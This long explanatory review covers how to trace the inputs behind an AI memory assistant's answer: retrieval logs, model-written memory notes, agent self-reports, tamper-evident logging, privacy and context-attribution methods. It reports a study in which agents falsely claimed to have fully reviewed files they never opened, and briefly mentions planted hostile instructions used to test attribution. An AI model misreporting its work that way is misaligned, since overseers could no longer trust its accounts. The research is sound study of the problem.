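Version 2 adds 0.05 to every note in version 1 and subtracts 0.10 from the baseline. Because each run uses exactly two notes, the changes cancel out. The allergy and Italian notes together give 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70 in version 1 and 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70 in version 2. The notes about early dinners and the pan give 0.45 in both. The other four pairs also have the same totals in both versions, and version 3 predicts the same six success rates.

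The company therefore can't tell from its log whether the note about the pan helps slightly, does nothing, or does harm. Another million menus would not help, because each would again use two notes. In general, if every run retrieves *k* items, anyone can add an amount *s* to the value *v* of every item and subtract *ks* from the baseline *b* without changing a single prediction:

(*b* − *ks*) + Σ(*v*ᵢ + *s*) = *b* + Σ*v*ᵢ, where both sums run over the *k* retrieved items

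In all three versions, the allergy note is worth 0.10 more than the Italian note. The company can therefore use the log to find out which of these notes is the most useful, but not to decide whether a note is worth keeping at all.

Standard statistical software makes this problem easy to miss. When many sets of values fit the data equally well, ridge regression, a common method, still returns one number for each note. That number depends partly on the method's rule for choosing among those sets, but the output doesn't show this.

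### What the theorem assumes

Behnam assumes that the average result of a run depends on the request and on which items the system retrieved. The table is also based on the assumption that the notes' contributions can be added together, which is often unrealistic. For example, a note about Ana's allergy and a note listing the ingredients of macarons might be useful only together.

The theorem also covers such combinations. Behnam allows groups of up to *d* items to have a joint effect, and defines an item's value as its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides each joint effect equally among the items that produce it. If the retrieval size is fixed, none of these values can be determined, whatever *d* is. Larger joint effects make the task harder, because the log must include at least *d* + 1 different retrieval sizes to determine every effect.

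In the simple case, where *d* is 1, two menu sizes can be enough. If the assistant sometimes retrieved only the allergy note, version 1 would predict a success rate of 0.60 and version 2 would predict 0.55, so the company could tell them apart. Behnam's own example adds one run with a single memory and one with three, after which the log can determine all four values. In practice, the company would need many such runs, because each one only succeeds or fails. It could also measure the baseline directly by running the assistant with no notes.

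Two other common arrangements cause similar trouble. If a system always retrieves two notes together, researchers can learn at most their combined value from the log. And if each question has its own set of memories, researchers who ask a question only once can learn the value of at most one memory in its set.

Behnam checked the retrieval logs of 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that they did not determine the value of any memory. Every configuration used a fixed retrieval size within each store, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks gave each question, document or conversation its own store. Logs from commercial products may be more informative. A system like *Generative Agents* includes as many memories as fit in the context, so the number varies and the theorem does not apply, although its log may have other gaps.

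### Retrieving differently in order to learn more

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, changes what the system retrieves so that later logs contain more information. All questions share one store, and the number of retrieved memories varies. LEDGER also reserves about 40% of the places for relevant memories that the system has seldom retrieved. It then estimates the values that can be determined from the log, with a margin of error, and labels the rest "undetermined".

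Varying the number of memories is not enough by itself. Behnam tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one passage, after pooling the passages into one store. An ordinary retriever that took the top three, five or eight memories determined only 0.1% of the values. For any one question, the top five always included the same top three, so those three memories never appeared apart. LEDGER broke up these groups by bringing in seldom-used memories, which raised the share to 79.7%.

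But some of the seldom-used memories displaced better ones. The next table compares LEDGER with ordinary retrieval on three benchmarks, including LongMemEval, which tests the memory of chat assistants. "Evidence found" is what ordinary retrieval had already found, as a share of the memories needed for the answers.

| Benchmark | Evidence found | Change in accuracy with LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 points |
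| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 points |

LEDGER reduced accuracy most where the ordinary retriever had little room for improvement. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 6.9 points on questions for which that retriever had found all the evidence, and rose by 0.7 points on the others. Choosing replacements at random from the whole store could determine nearly all the values, but it lowered accuracy by at least 13.3 points.

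These comparisons also leave out the accuracy lost by sharing a store. On LongMemEval, moving from separate stores to a shared one reduced accuracy by 15.7 points, because the retriever had many more irrelevant memories to choose from. An assistant that already keeps all of a user's notes together, like Ana's, would not lose further accuracy this way, but it would sometimes leave out a similar note to make room for a seldom-used one. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable for restaurant suggestions, but a designer would probably want to exempt notes about allergies.

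Even a value that the log determines may not measure a causal effect. The retriever chooses notes to suit the request, so a note can look valuable because it is often retrieved for easy requests. If the system retrieves "likes Italian food" mostly when Ana wants an ordinary dinner, and ordinary dinners usually go well, the note will look valuable whether or not it helped. Behnam acknowledges that values estimated from such logs describe an association between retrieval and success. They would measure the notes' effects if, for example, the choice of notes did not depend on the request.

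### An item's average value and its effect on one answer

The theorem concerns an item's average contribution across many runs, but Ana asked about one menu. Her allergy note might change the outcome of only one request in fifty, which would give it an average value of about 0.02. If that request was for macarons, the note could still be the whole reason the assistant suggested something else. A note with a high average value may also have had nothing to do with the lemon sorbet.

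The theorem does not rule out the removal test for a single answer, because that test creates a new run instead of relying on the logged ones. But the table shows how much the result changes depending on whether the investigator removes the note from the context or from the store. Suppose the assistant originally retrieved the allergy and Italian notes, and version 1 gives the true values. Removing the allergy note from the context leaves only the Italian note and lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.50, so the allergy note's value is 0.20.

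If the investigator instead deletes the allergy note from the store, the retriever may replace it with the note about early dinners. The chance of success then falls only to 0.55. The drop of 0.15 shows how much better the allergy note was than its replacement, a difference the company could already have worked out from its log. Because the replay still uses two notes, it, like the log, can't show what would happen if the allergy note were removed and not replaced.

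### What remains of premise 4

Premise 4 does not hold for all retrieval systems. Selection explained a great deal when GPT-5-mini answered questions about conversations it had never seen, but very little when an agent repaired software. It also did not explain why two models given the same evidence usually reached different answers.

A weaker version of the premise does hold. If an accurate log shows that the June search did not deliver Ana's allergy note, then that search did not bring the note's text into the menu, and nobody has to run an experiment or ask the model to establish this. If the search did deliver the note, the log shows only that the note could have influenced the menu. The search can have contributed no more than the items it delivered, and it may have contributed all, some or none of them.

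Even if the note is missing, the allergy may appear elsewhere in the model's context, such as in an earlier message in the same conversation, a user profile, or a second note. The engineer should check these before telling Ana that the assistant had no information about her allergy.

We can't tell from the log whether the menu would have been safe if the search had found the note. In the macaron test, the model sometimes gave an unsuitable answer even with the needed fact in its context. The failed search explains why the note had no effect on the menu, but only another run with the note included can show whether the assistant would have used it.

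## When the record is incomplete, wrong or written by the model

An engineer can conclude that the June search did not deliver Ana's allergy note only if the log of that search is complete and correct. Premise 2 covers part of this, because the retriever records the same scores it uses to pick the notes. But the log may also contain fields the retriever did not produce, such as the message a note came from or the agent's reason for searching. A language model often writes these fields, and it can get them wrong even when it fills them in at the right moment.

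### Memories that go beyond the conversation

In some memory systems, a model writes a short note about a conversation and cites the passages the note is based on. If the note is false or the citations are incomplete, the log of a later search can record the selection accurately and still mislead readers about where the information came from.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that models had written about long conversations, 200 from each of two datasets. Their method, DerivAudit, judges each note twice. The first judgement uses only the passages the model cited. The second also uses up to 12 passages found by a BM25 search of the conversation. The search covers only what was said before the model wrote the note, since the model could not have relied on anything later.

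The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the notes in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of these notes, so only their citations were at fault. Between 17% and 21% of all the notes remained unsupported. Models made most of these judgements, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.0% of it. Because the search returned only a few passages, it may have missed support elsewhere in the conversation for a few of the remaining notes.

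DerivAudit tests whether messages support a note, not whether they influenced the model that wrote it. If the model cites one message and a wider search finds the evidence in another, the model may have used the second message without citing it, or it may have guessed correctly. Finding the evidence therefore doesn't correct the record of how the model wrote the note, and an engineer tracing a mistake can't assume that either message was the source.

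Unsupported notes often combine facts that are true separately. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." To support this note, the conversation has to establish that the user moved, that the user took the job, and that the job was the reason for the move. If the user mentions the job in April and the move in May, a model could combine the two facts into this note even though the user moved to be near family and never said the job was the reason.

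One of the datasets contained a similar error. A man called Tim said that he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the note recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The passages cited for this note seemed to support it, and the judges found the mistake only when they saw more of the conversation. In the other dataset, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the note recorded that she was actively building one.

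Another model could check each note before the system stores it. Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers on the 391 notes whose status they could determine. Of these notes, 78 were unsupported or contradicted, and the table shows the share of those 78 that each model accepted.

| Checking model | Cited passages only | With wider history | With wider history and a list of the note's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
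| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 90% | 88% |

The models accepted more of the supported notes when they had the wider history. Gemma, for instance, accepted 97% with it and 84% without it. But Gemma and Llama also accepted more of the bad notes.

A further experiment suggests that Qwen accepted false notes because the true details in them made the false combination plausible. The researchers gave it false notes that combined details from different parts of a conversation, and it accepted between 65% and 88% of them, depending on how they asked. When they replaced those details with irrelevant text of the same length, it accepted at most 10%.

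Stricter checking can make models reject supported notes. When the researchers asked the models to confirm four extra true statements along with each supported note, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%. Rejecting a good note can do as much harm as storing a bad one. In a controlled test, removing a correct memory raised the failure rate by at least 93 percentage points on questions that needed it, and distorting a memory raised it by at least 84 points on questions that the distortion affected.

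Notes can also change after a system has stored them. Liu and Zhao followed notes through rounds of rewriting and merging. With Gemma as the writer, the share of notes that misstated when something happened rose from 8.4% at first to 69.7% by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Rewriting could also easily drop the first "may" from a note that Ana "may be allergic to tree nuts and will have a test in May". An engineer could discover this only by comparing the note with Ana's own words, so the store should keep those words or a link to them.

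### Reasons that the agent records as it works

Vispute and Kadam's format for recording an agent's reasons, the Agent Execution Record, has three fields for the agent to fill in at each step. Intent is why the agent chose the action, observation is what it concluded from the result, and inference is how that conclusion changes its plan.

In their database example, the agent's stated intent is to find out which machine is refusing connections. The tool returns a line of status codes that shows an error on the third machine. The agent's observation is that this explains the reported failures, and its inference is that it should now investigate the third machine. An ordinary log would contain only the command and the status codes.

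Vispute and Kadam give the example of two agents that take identical actions for different reasons. They also point out that a model's ordinary output does not always include its conclusions, and that the wording of those conclusions varies between runs. If the conclusions were recorded in fixed fields, a company could search thousands of runs to find, for example, how often its agent changes its plan after the first step.

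The fields may still describe the agent's decision inaccurately, or contain plausible phrases that mean little. Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, yet hospitals and courts rely on them for review. The comparison supports keeping such records, since a stated reason gives others something to challenge. It gives less reason to believe them, because people can also give detailed and confident reasons for choices they never made.

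### Comparing the agent's report with its actions

Vispute and Kadam also propose a partial test. Three programs outside the agent's control log what it does: one intercepts its requests to tools, one records the commands it runs, and one watches for file changes. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the agent leaves out a call, invents one, or misreports the tool or its inputs. In one mismatch they describe, an agent reports searching the Montreal region, but its request specified Ashburn.

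The same comparison would work for Ana's assistant. If its record lists a search for her allergies but the intercepted query was "Italian dinner ideas", the mismatch is easy to detect. If the query was "Ana dietary restrictions", the record matches, regardless of why the model ran the search.

The score therefore can't settle the case that Vispute and Kadam use to argue for recording reasons. If each of the two agents reported its actions correctly but gave the other agent's reason, both would receive a perfect score. A match shows only that the reason is consistent with the action, although a mismatch can cast doubt on a stated reason, as when an agent claims to have ruled out a network fault but never tested the network.

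The paper also reports no fidelity scores. It describes a plan to validate the method, which includes having experts rate the stated intent of 50 steps, and leaves the full results to later work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport their actions. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Each set of files fit in the model's context. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

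By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. The agents wrote these reports immediately after the work, with the record of their tool calls available to them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

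A model classified the wording of the reports, but the researchers used the logs to measure directly which files the agents had opened. Fields that an agent fills in after each step may be more accurate than a report at the end of a long run, but this experiment did not test that. Still, if Ana's assistant tells her it checked all her saved notes, the evidence is a good reason to look at the log before believing it.

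### What the software misses

A log written by software can also be wrong. One common problem is that the software logs an action when the agent requests it, not when it succeeds. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never took effect. A log of requests alone would have shown all 40 as completed.

A retrieval log can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the software logs five notes when the retriever selects them, and a later step drops the fifth because the context is full. The log correctly records the selection, as premise 2 requires, but an engineer who reads it as a list of what the model received will be wrong about the fifth note. To avoid this, the software should also log the context just before it runs the model.

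Other logs lose information because of limits set to save space. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S examined, a tool that could replay only 2 megabytes of each session would miss 48.1% of the data.

Some information never enters the log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that agent logs cover operations, such as tool calls and their results, more consistently than reasons or permissions. Vispute and Kadam propose combining logs from inside the agent's software with observations from outside it, but few systems do this. The review also concludes that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence the software did not record during the run.

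An incomplete log matters most when someone draws a conclusion from a missing entry. If the June log contains no search for Ana's allergies, the assistant may not have run one, or it may have searched through a component that wasn't connected to the log. An engineer needs to know which components the log covers before telling Ana that the search never happened.

### Who can change the record

The company that runs Ana's assistant also holds its logs. If she has an allergic reaction and blames the assistant, the company may be better off without an entry showing that the model received her allergy note and suggested almond cake anyway.

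In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues looked for protection against later changes to logs and found little sign of it. As far as the published descriptions show, operators of the systems they compare could edit, shorten or reorder the logs. Such logs are good enough for engineers fixing their own product, but an outside auditor has to trust that the operator hasn't changed them.

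Techniques for exposing changes have existed for decades. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply them to AI agents. Their system uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if anyone alters the data. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

entry *n* contains *H*(entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 51. A company that controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash. The system therefore groups entries into batches of, say, 100 and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, which the company cannot rewrite. Each published hash depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

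The researchers tested this by tampering with simulated logs of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain of hashes alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against, but the batch hashes caught those. Only the published hashes could expose a complete, internally consistent second version of the log.

Protecting logs seems to take too little time, storage and money to justify leaving them unprotected. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes with all the protections, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that keeps tamper-evident records and also checks each action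 before the agent carries it out.

These methods show whether somebody changed an entry after the software wrote it, not whether the entry was true. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, points out that a permanent log can preserve a model's wrong judgement. Such a log would protect the entry about Tim's four months of violin lessons from editing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee a complete record. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and if an attacker takes over the computer, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards.

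They deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between models and versions and partly because it raises privacy concerns. Vispute and Kadam include it. A company can protect either kind of record with hashes, but hashing stated reasons can mislead readers. Someone who learns that nobody has altered the words "checking for allergies before planning the meal" may wrongly take this as proof that the words explain the search.

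Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no single organisation controls every stage of a language model's development and use. One company might run Ana's assistant, another the model, and a third the memory store. Each could then have an intact log that covers only its own software.

The law so far requires less than these systems can provide. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A dinner planner is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the logging requirement probably would not apply to it.

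### What the record reveals about users

The most useful log for explaining Ana's menu would contain her request, the exact text of her allergy note, and perhaps the conversation behind it, so the log would also be a partial medical history. Other private information can get into a log by accident. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 of about 102,000 raw records, across 16 of their 45 sessions.

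Their own system stores a list of events with coded references to the files involved, but no message text. The list took up 20% of the space of the original records and contained none of the suspected passwords. In Ana's case, though, a log like this would leave out the exact wording of the note the model received.

One possible compromise is to remove names and addresses from the log. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on 240 simulated runs of software that handles customer records, 210 of which contained a planted fault. In one faulty run, the software returned 16 records belonging to the wrong customer instead of 64 belonging to the right one. A repair program received the log and had to correct the fault.

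With the full log, the repair program produced the right output in all 210 faulty runs. When the researchers removed identifying text by searching for common patterns, such as email addresses, the figure fell to 140 because the program could no longer check whether the records belonged to the customer in the request. The customer was still identifiable in 225 of the 240 runs, because clues such as an encoded email address remained elsewhere in the log.

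A better method was to make the comparison before sharing the log. The software replaced the names with a statement such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The program again succeeded in all 210 cases, and a search for identifying text found none. But anyone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 runs from the record counts alone. Removing certain counts stopped this without preventing any repairs.

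Ana's engineer could use the same approach for some questions. To find out whether the assistant retrieved another user's allergy note by mistake, the engineer needs to know only whether the note's owner and the person asking are different people. But somebody has to decide in advance which comparisons to keep. Xu and colleagues also tried a second, independently written repair program. It succeeded in all 42 faulty cases when the log used consistent false names, but in 39 when it used the prepared comparisons. Two of the three failures occurred because the prepared version left out a setting the program needed.

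Companies can also limit who reads the full record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends restricting access by role, limiting how long companies keep logs, and extracting only the evidence that a dispute requires. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system gives each event its own encryption key, so a company can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The auditor still depends on the company's cooperation, because the company holds the keys and the stored text.

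Ana may also ask the company to delete her allergy note. Deleting it from the store would leave a copy in every log entry that recorded the text given to the model, and removing those entries would break the chain of hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing the encrypted text separately from the chain, so the company can destroy the encryption keys and keep the hashes. They caution that this may not satisfy data-protection law everywhere, because the remaining details could still identify a person. After the keys are destroyed, an auditor can confirm that the June entry existed and that nobody changed it, but can no longer read the note that the model received.

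## Explaining an answer from the record

A complete log can show that the model received Ana's allergy note, but not whether the note changed the menu. An investigator can find out by using the log to set up new runs.

### Removing items from the recorded context

The investigator rebuilds the June context word for word from the retrieval record, then removes a note and runs the same version of the model again. The other notes stay as recorded, so the retriever cannot replace the one removed.

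Comparing whole menus is awkward because they vary from run to run. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) instead keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it without the removed text. This is possible because a language model gives every possible next word a probability. To examine the dessert separately from the risotto, the investigator can select a few words, such as "lemon sorbet", and calculate their probability given the context and the answer up to that point.

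ContextCite has four steps:

1. Divide the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the pieces and calculate the probability *p* of the original words. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Find one number for each piece, plus a baseline, so that adding up the baseline and the numbers for the pieces still present comes as close as possible to the log-odds of each run.

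Each piece's number is its score. In an invented example, Ana asks whether she can eat an almond cake, and the model answers no. Note A records her tree-nut allergy, note B that a dessert once put her in hospital, and note C that she likes Italian food.

| Notes in the context | Probability of "no" | Log-odds (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | 3 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.88 | 2 |
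| B and C | 0.50 | 0 |
| C alone | 0.27 | −1 |

Every row fits a baseline of −1, plus 3 if A is present and 1 if B is present, so the scores are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The baseline also shows that the model would have said no 27% of the time without any notes.

The table also shows why the method uses log-odds. Removing B lowers the probability by 0.07 when A is in the context and by 0.23 when it isn't, but it lowers the log-odds by 1 both times. A single score can therefore describe B's effect in both cases.

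With three notes, an investigator could try all eight combinations. A long document has too many to try, so ContextCite assumes that most sentences have no effect on a given statement and fits the scores with LASSO, which sets weak ones to zero. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. Across two small models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time. They also planted hostile instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This test favoured ContextCite, since text that takes over an answer has an unusually strong influence on it.

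Random removal also helps with duplicates. Suppose note B repeats the allergy, and the log-odds are 3 with either copy or both but −1 with neither. Removing one note at a time would give each copy a score of 0. If ContextCite tried every combination equally often, the best-fitting scores would be 2 for each copy, because some runs lack both (LASSO would shrink these scores slightly). An engineer would then know to check both copies. However, the scores also imply that deleting one copy would lower the log-odds by 2, when it would leave them unchanged.

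The method does much worse when the second copy of a fact is in the model's training data. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could tell if a claim came from training or from the passages. On a seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They got better results by removing all the passages at once and looking only at the disputed number in the answer. The change in the model's probabilities at that point distinguished the two kinds of claim with an average score of 0.79 across six models. But on claims that the seven-billion-parameter model could produce without any passages, the score fell to 0.65, so the test partly measured what the model had learned in training instead of what it used to answer. Across the six models, at most 45% of the claims the test flagged came from training. Personal facts such as Ana's allergy avoid this problem.

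### The cost of removal, and a newer method

*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long conversations with AI agents, reports that each ContextCite analysis took 64 runs over the conversation, while methods that read the model's attention weights took one. One set of conversations had a median of 77 sentences, so 64 runs could not determine every sentence's score without the assumption that most scores are zero.

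ContextCite also needs the model's probabilities. Abbas and colleagues note that the leading commercial models do not provide these in the form such tests require. A company that rents its model may have to generate many answers with and without a note and count how often they differ. Zhou and colleagues ran removal tests in advance and used the results to train models to report influence.

The newest work tries to reduce the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token without removing every token in turn. The method calculates how the output would change if a token's connection to the rest of the text were weakened slightly, and from this predicts the effect of removing the token completely. A single backward pass through the network does this calculation for every token. The method then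 uses small changes in random combinations to correct the estimates for larger changes. Where the estimates look least reliable, it removes the token and measures the effect directly.

If ε is the error that the investigator will accept, the number of runs grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

Context length does not appear in this formula. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do much better. Their guarantee holds only if the effects of combined changes shrink quickly enough. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter model.

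Like any method that removes one piece at a time, this one can miss duplicates. It offers little benefit if Ana's context holds ten notes, since testing ten removals takes little compute. It could be much more useful to someone who needs to know which words in a 200-page contract affected an answer.

### Varying what the retriever delivers

If the allergy note never reached the context, there is nothing to remove. An engineer who suspects that note can add it and run the model again. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) developed a way to estimate the effects of many notes, including ones the retriever never selects.

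For a given request, they divide the effect of keeping a note in the store into two factors:

effect of storing the note = Pr(the note is retrieved) × effect of the note once retrieved

The retrieval record provides evidence of how likely a note is to reach the context, but measuring the note's effect once it is there takes an experiment. Suppose the allergy note reaches the context in 10% of runs and raises the chance of a suitable menu by 30 percentage points when it does. Storing the note then raises the chance by only 3 points overall. An engineer who saw only the 3-point gain might delete the note as useless, when the problem is that the retriever rarely finds it.

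Deleting a note from the store changes nothing if the retriever never selects it. A deletion test therefore gives that note an estimated effect of zero, however useful it might have been if retrieved.

Behnam and Wang therefore randomise the retrieval. In their main setting, the context has six places. The retriever fills four with its top-ranked memories, and the software fills the other two from a pool of about 32 to 36 memories. Over 90 runs, the two random places provide 180 openings, so each memory in a pool of 32 gets five or six. The estimate is then simple:

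effect once retrieved ≈ average score with the memory − average score without it

The software sets the probabilities itself, so a memory's random appearances do not depend on how easy the request is. Ordinary retrieval logs lack this advantage. The estimate still compares a memory with whatever would replace it, as we would expect from the theorem on fixed-size retrieval.

In one example, a user asks which streaming service they started using most recently. The answer is Disney+, and a relevant memory mentions a free trial there the month before. That memory ranked 23rd of 458, too low for the retriever to select. The researchers first removed memories from the store at random, but the retrieved memories were the same in all 90 runs, and the relevant memory's estimated effect was exactly zero. When they randomised the retrieval instead, the memory was retrieved six times and raised the answer's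 score by an estimated 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.33.

Retrievers often miss memories that an answer requires. On the LongMemEval benchmark, the retriever never selected 54% of them. Retrieving more memories would not easily fix this. In Mem0, an average store held 291 memories, and recovering 90% of the missed ones would have meant retrieving 286.

Behnam and Wang checked how often a required memory received a higher estimate than one that was not required. This happened 54% of the time with random removal from the store, barely better than guessing, and 66% of the time with randomised retrieval. The two methods did equally well for memories that the retriever nearly always selected, so the improvement came from the memories that ordinary retrieval missed.

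On LoCoMo, the figure rose from 58% to 78% when the researchers estimated a memory's effect separately for each question instead of averaging over questions. But these estimates were almost useless for predicting the memory's effect on other questions. The method can therefore help explain one menu, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of Ana's notes to keep.

When an answer needs several memories together, the score for one of them can be misleading, because a required memory can make the answer worse by itself. One user asked how many hours they had spent gaming in total, and the correct answer was 140. A memory that recorded 10 hours for one game lowered the score by an estimated 0.26, because the model tended to report that figure instead of the total.

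### What randomised retrieval costs

Random memories replace ones the retriever ranked higher, which could make answers worse. On 30 questions, the average score was 0.223 with ordinary retrieval and 0.197 when two places went to random memories. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. It rose on 14 questions, fell on 10 and stayed the same on 6. The difference of 0.026 could easily be due to chance, but with only 30 questions, the data are also consistent with a loss three times as large.

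The average is negative because of two questions that ordinary retrieval already answered well, with scores of 0.87 and 1.00. Ana's requests may follow the same pattern, with random notes doing the most harm when the retriever had already found the right ones. A company could avoid this risk to her by running the experiment on copies of recorded requests and never showing her the results, but it would still have to pay for the 90 runs.

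Choosing the pool is a harder problem. The researchers made sure it contained the memories relevant to their questions, but an engineer would not know in advance which memories those are. The researchers tried three practical rules for choosing the pool, and these found almost none of the relevant memories. The method also gives no estimate for a memory the retriever selects every time, because there are no runs without it. For such a memory, an investigator can go back to removal.

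### Choosing the passages before writing

Both kinds of experiment are run after the system has produced an answer, to find out what influenced it. Another approach is to design the writing process so that less of this has to be worked out afterward.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the writing into three steps. A model first selects short extracts from the documents, then sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, using that sentence's group of extracts and the sentences already written. The software attaches each group to its sentence as the citation.

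Here the extracts come before the sentence, so they could have influenced it. The order is reversed when a model writes "Berlin" and then looks for a document that agrees. The record of the design shows that the software gave the extracts to the writing step and marked them as its material. It does not show that the sentence depended on the extracts or that they support it.

The model also received more than the extracts, because Slobodkin and colleagues marked them inside the documents and left the surrounding text in place. In their most efficient version, which they chose for the human evaluation, the model planned and wrote the sentences together, so it had access to every extract while writing each sentence.

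People who checked this version's answers to questions found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for a standard method that cites whole documents. For summaries, the standard method did better, at 89.3% against 79.9%. About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support. The missing details often appeared right next to the marked extract, as we would expect if the model was reading the surrounding text.

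A stricter design would delete everything except the selected extracts before the model wrote each sentence. If the model received only the note that Ana likes Italian food, the text of her allergy note could not directly influence that sentence. The allergy note could still have an indirect effect, because the model read all the notes when it chose the extracts, and earlier sentences may carry information forward.

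Designs of this kind also can't exclude what the model learned in training. The note about Italian food doesn't mention lemon sorbet, so that suggestion must have come from somewhere else. Even if a selected passage did recommend sorbet, the model might have suggested it anyway. But the stricter design makes the removal test easier, because an investigator has only one or two extracts to remove for each sentence.

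### Inserting quotations mechanically

Software can guarantee more about a quotation than about a sentence a model writes. *Deterministic Quoting*, a blog post by mattyyeung, who works on medical devices, describes a system in which the model chooses a passage by writing its reference code. The software discards any quotation the model wrote, looks up the code, and inserts the stored text. The reader sees this text in a coloured box, separate from the model's prose.

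The design guarantees that the words in the box match the stored passage, much as where-provenance identifies the cell a phone number came from. In a test with 60 questions, none of the quotations contained invented text, as expected, and the share of answers with invented claims outside the box fell from 12% to 2%. The drop is encouraging, but the test was small and used private data.

Other systems offer similar guarantees. Anthropic's software divides documents into sentences that Claude can cite. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software extracts the quoted text and guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system that restricts the model while it writes, so that quotations can contain only words copied exactly from the source.

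An exact quotation may not support the sentence next to it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four medical guidelines and 222 invented clinical questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Another model then judged whether the quotations alone established each claim.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims with full support from their quotations |
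|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Mechanical quotation would help Claude Haiku 4.5, which often misquoted the guidelines, but would barely help Claude Opus 5, whose quotations were nearly all exact. When the quotations didn't fully support an Opus claim, they usually supported part of it but left out some of the details.

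Zhang and colleagues then searched the same sections for better quotations, which raised the share of Opus claims with full support to 85.1%. This helps a doctor check an answer, but a quotation that software finds afterwards can be evidence that a passage supports a claim without showing that the passage influenced the answer.

The table below sets out what each design guarantees if the software works correctly.

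| Design | True by construction | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Mark extracts, then write | The writing step received the marked extracts | Whether the sentence used them, the nearby text or training |
| Write from the extracts alone | No other retrieved text entered that step directly | Whether the sentence used the extracts or training |
| Insert quotations mechanically | The displayed words match the stored text | Whether the quotation influenced or supports the prose |

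### Describing the log in plain language

Ana is unlikely to read a table of scores, but a language model could turn the log into a few sentences. The model would be writing this explanation after the fact and could still make things up. But software can check each claim against the log before Ana sees it, which isn't possible when the model explains an answer without a log.

Suppose a model receives the log of the June search, in which the allergy note ranked fourth when only two places were available, and writes the five claims in this table.

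| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The search used the words "dinner plans Friday" | Compare with the query field | Correct |
| The model received notes about your free Friday and a pasta restaurant | Compare with the delivered text | Correct |
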